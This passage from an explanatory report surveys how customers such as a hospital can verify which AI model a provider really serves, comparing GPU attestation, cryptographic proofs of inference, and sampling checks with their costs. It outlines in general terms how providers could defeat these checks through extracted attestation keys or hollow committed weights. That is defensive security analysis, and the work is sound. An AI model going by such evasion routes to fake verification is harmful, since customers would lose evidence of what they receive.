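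The hash doesn't show what the weights are, so a provider could have used a cheap model from the first day. *Attestable Audit* (2026) covers part of that gap by having an auditing program run a benchmark on the secret weights inside an attested machine and certify the result for that hash. The result could be, for example, a score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. The hospital could then look for the same hash in the production server's report. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could use this method to link their findings to the model that customers get.

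The server program is the difficult part for a large provider, because it would have to publish its router, filters and serving software, or let someone customers trust inspect them.

Attestation could also strengthen a training record. If a protected machine ran the signing service described earlier, the cluster's operator couldn't alter that service from outside. Some of the necessary hardware was not yet available when Spoczynski and Melara designed their system for hashing models on the GPU. They listed hardware attestation as a future feature that depended on TDX Connect, Intel's secure link between a protected virtual machine and an accelerator.

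### What deployed systems attest, and what it costs

NVIDIA has built TEEs into its H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, and *OTRO* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building services on them. The TEEs protect the customer's data and let others check the state of the GPU, but they don't identify the model, because the software has to hash the weights.

The protection costs little on a busy server. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 with and without it:

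| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites an overhead of under 7% for a model of that size and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models have lower overhead because most of it comes from encrypting the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

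In Tinfoil's worst-case test, its hash check made reading the weights from a fast disk take about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the check adds no overhead. Of the services described here, only Tinfoil's clearly attests the model's identity, and the company wrote in 2026 that it had seen no other provider offer as strong a guarantee.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect its users' data. A phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and the servers delete the data after answering. Model files get the same protection against tampering as the operating system, but Apple's promise to publish measurements covers only code. A user can therefore tell that a server runs software Apple has logged, but not which model Apple put on it. Outsiders who test the software in Apple's research environment run demonstration models,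 according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company is extending the system to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple still approves all the software, and it said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

The hospital can't turn any of this on by itself. *From Models to Services* points out that a customer can't enable a TEE or check its attestation report unless the provider allows it.

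### When the provider owns the machine

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the processors that these systems depend on: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on newer DDR5 machines. The equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). With TEE.fail, researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, then used such keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection as well, so that a GPU could run AI workloads outside any TEE.

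Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

That position is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger who must break into a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring for a hospital that wants to check the company that owns the data centre. With an extracted key, the company could sign a report containing the correct measurement and root hash while serving a 4-bit copy from an ordinary machine. Every check in the procedure above would pass because the key is genuine. Checking that the processor has the latest updates wouldn't help either, because the machines in the TEE.fail experiments had them.

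Attestation is still worth having from such a company. It catches accidental changes to the weights and staff who swap a model without compromising the hardware. To bypass it, the company would have to attack its own servers and keep everyone involved quiet, and it would have difficulty explaining the attack later as a load-balancing mistake. But a determined provider with its own machines can probably still bypass attestation.

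An attestation report is stronger evidence when different companies own the model and the machines. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference makes this distinction, treating the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider as separate parties. If a cloud company houses the servers and denies the model's owner physical access, the two companies would have to cooperate to forge a report. The hospital should therefore ask who has physical access to the servers as well as which chips the provider uses.

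Apple plans for attackers with physical access. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival, and routes requests so that nobody can steer a chosen user's data to a compromised machine. Apple's *SOC 3* (2025) records that the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over the setup of these servers during the year to July 2025. The routing protects individual users from spies, but it wouldn't hinder a company swapping the model for everybody. Apple's rule for Google's data centres is more relevant to that problem. It requires that where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation must rest on keys from at least two independent vendors, so one extracted key isn't enough.

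Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's virtual machines. It also lists a flaw in AMD's signature checks that Google found in 2025. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update, and clients then have to reject reports from machines without it.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

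A cryptographic proof relies on checks that can take far less computation than the work they check, and it doesn't depend on the hardware. Suppose a GPU returns *Y* as the product of two matrices, *X* and *W*. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *Yr* with *X*(*Wr*). If *Y* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided *r* comes from a large enough range. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Slalom, an older system, uses this method to let a small TEE check an ordinary GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) develops a similar arrangement for attention, which the simple test doesn't cover.

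That verifier has to know *W*, but the customer of a closed model doesn't know it. With a cryptographic proof, the provider instead publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it can't later match to other weights. The hospital sends its prompt and a random number that determines the sampling. The provider returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt and number under published rules, give exactly this answer. Unlike a TLS connection, the proof is evidence that anyone can check years later.

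Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system that builds on the sumcheck protocol, which lets someone verify a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider claims that the values of

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*

add up to 9 when *x* and *y* each take the values 0 and 1. The exchange goes like this:

1. The provider adds up the terms for *y* only and sends what is left, the formula 7*x* + 1.
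2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9. It then picks a random number for *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 36.
3. The provider sends *g*(5, *y*), which is 10 + 16*y*.
4. The verifier checks that 10 and 26 add up to 36. It picks a random number for *y*, say 4, where the formula gives 74.
5. The verifier works out *g*(5, 4) for itself and gets 74, so it accepts the claim.

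A provider that claimed 10 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula and the true one almost certainly differ at the verifier's random number, and the provider then has another false claim to defend. Sable draws these numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. The verifier evaluated *g* once instead of four times, and a sum with a billion terms would take only 30 rounds. In a real proof, *g* depends on the weights and intermediate results, and the provider uses its commitment to prove the one value the verifier needs. The provider also computes the "random" numbers by hashing the messages so far, so the proof requires no back-and-forth with the verifier.

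The rules have to specify every rounding step, and ordinary GPU arithmetic doesn't meet that standard. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems.

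### How long the proofs take

In 2024, zkLLM could prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a given answer in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, introduced a faster method in 2025 that takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for the much smaller GPT-2. By 2026, proofs covered far larger models. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes alongside his own system, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token.

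| System | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds | Yes |

The zkLLM time comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which found that proving took 249 times as long as running the model. Sable's ratio is 41 to 50. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU deployment needs to read the same text. Each ratio has a different baseline, so the ratios can't be used to rank the systems.

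Reported times can differ even for the same system. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured 34 seconds for zkLLM with 1,024 tokens, excluding the one-off setup. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size. *NanoZK* (2026) clearly states that its GPU times for GPT-2 are projections from much smaller tests, not measurements.

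Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The hospital wouldn't have to wait for it, because the provider can send the letter first and the proof later. But the proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, which is fine for an auditor who samples a few letters but excessive for every letter. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal closed weights, and recommends the system for open models.

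FlashProve hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 MB, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't verify random sampling, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

The start-up Attestable announced zero-knowledge proofs of inference in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable described its results as alpha, measured on a single H100 using integer matrix multiplication, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

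A valid proof over secret weights can still mislead. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a provider could commit to weights with the declared size and shape in which most of the numbers have no useful effect on the output. It could then run a much smaller model and still produce valid proofs for the large one. As with an attested hash, the remedy is for someone the hospital trusts to evaluate the committed weights.

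### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

If the verifier has the weights, it can recompute a sample of the answers. In TOPLOC (2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint of selected features of the model's activations, recorded as the model generates an answer. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and checks whether the activations are consistent with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together. The hospital could use this method to check a random selection of answers after receiving them from the company that runs its summarising model.

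The fingerprint has to allow for rounding, so the result is only statistical and a small change could go unnoticed, as it could when training is replayed with a tolerance. A customer of a closed model can't use TOPLOC at all because, as Song notes, TOPLOC and similar methods need the weights, the full text that the model received and the sampling seed.

*Towards Verifiable AI* requires less of the verifier. The provider hashes all the model's intermediate values into a tree, which took 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. It then reveals the values along a path through the network and the weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes that path in about 12 milliseconds. The method assumes that a different model would leave a clearly different trace. It also reveals a few of the weights each time, which a provider that keeps its weights secret may not accept. *Privacy-Preserving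 Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) presents another check that takes little computation, built on methods for running a model without showing the provider the customer's text.

Song's own proposal combines sampling with cryptographic proofs. The provider runs its normal floating-point software, commits to a record of the computation, and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct within a published tolerance. If half the computation is bad, the chance that 105 random pieces all miss the bad part is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. So many pieces are needed because a dishonest provider could privately generate proofs until one passed. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would stay below 2⁻⁴⁰.

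At the default setting, however, a provider could skip almost half the work on every answer without failing the check. A proof takes 6.6 times as much computation if that share is lowered to a tenth. Among the complete tests for which the paper's summary gives a proving time, the largest used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and its proof took 450 seconds. Song says the formal argument that this version hides its secrets is unfinished. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, so others still need to check it.

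The table shows what a hospital could get from each kind of evidence in late 2026.

| Evidence | What the hospital has to trust | Cost | Open weights needed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested server with published weights | The chip makers, the machine's physical security and whoever checked the code | About 3% of throughput on a busy GPU | Yes | On sale, for example from Tinfoil |
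| Attested server with secret weights | The same, and whoever evaluated the weights | Similar, plus the evaluation | No | Possible now, if the provider opens its server program to inspection |
| Exact proof that doesn't hide the weights | Cryptography and the published rules | 41 to 50 times the computation | In practice, yes | Public research code from Solberg |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography, and whoever evaluated the weights | 71 to 93 times the reading time for FlashProve | No | Research systems and one company's alpha results |
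| Proof of sampled pieces | Cryptography and the published tolerance | 450 seconds for a very small model | No | Preprint and public code from Song |
| Activation fingerprint | The verifier and a statistical tolerance | Rerunning the sampled answers | The verifier needs them | Published methods that the provider has to add |
| Revealed path through the network | That different models leave different traces | Milliseconds | No, but each check reveals some | Research prototype |
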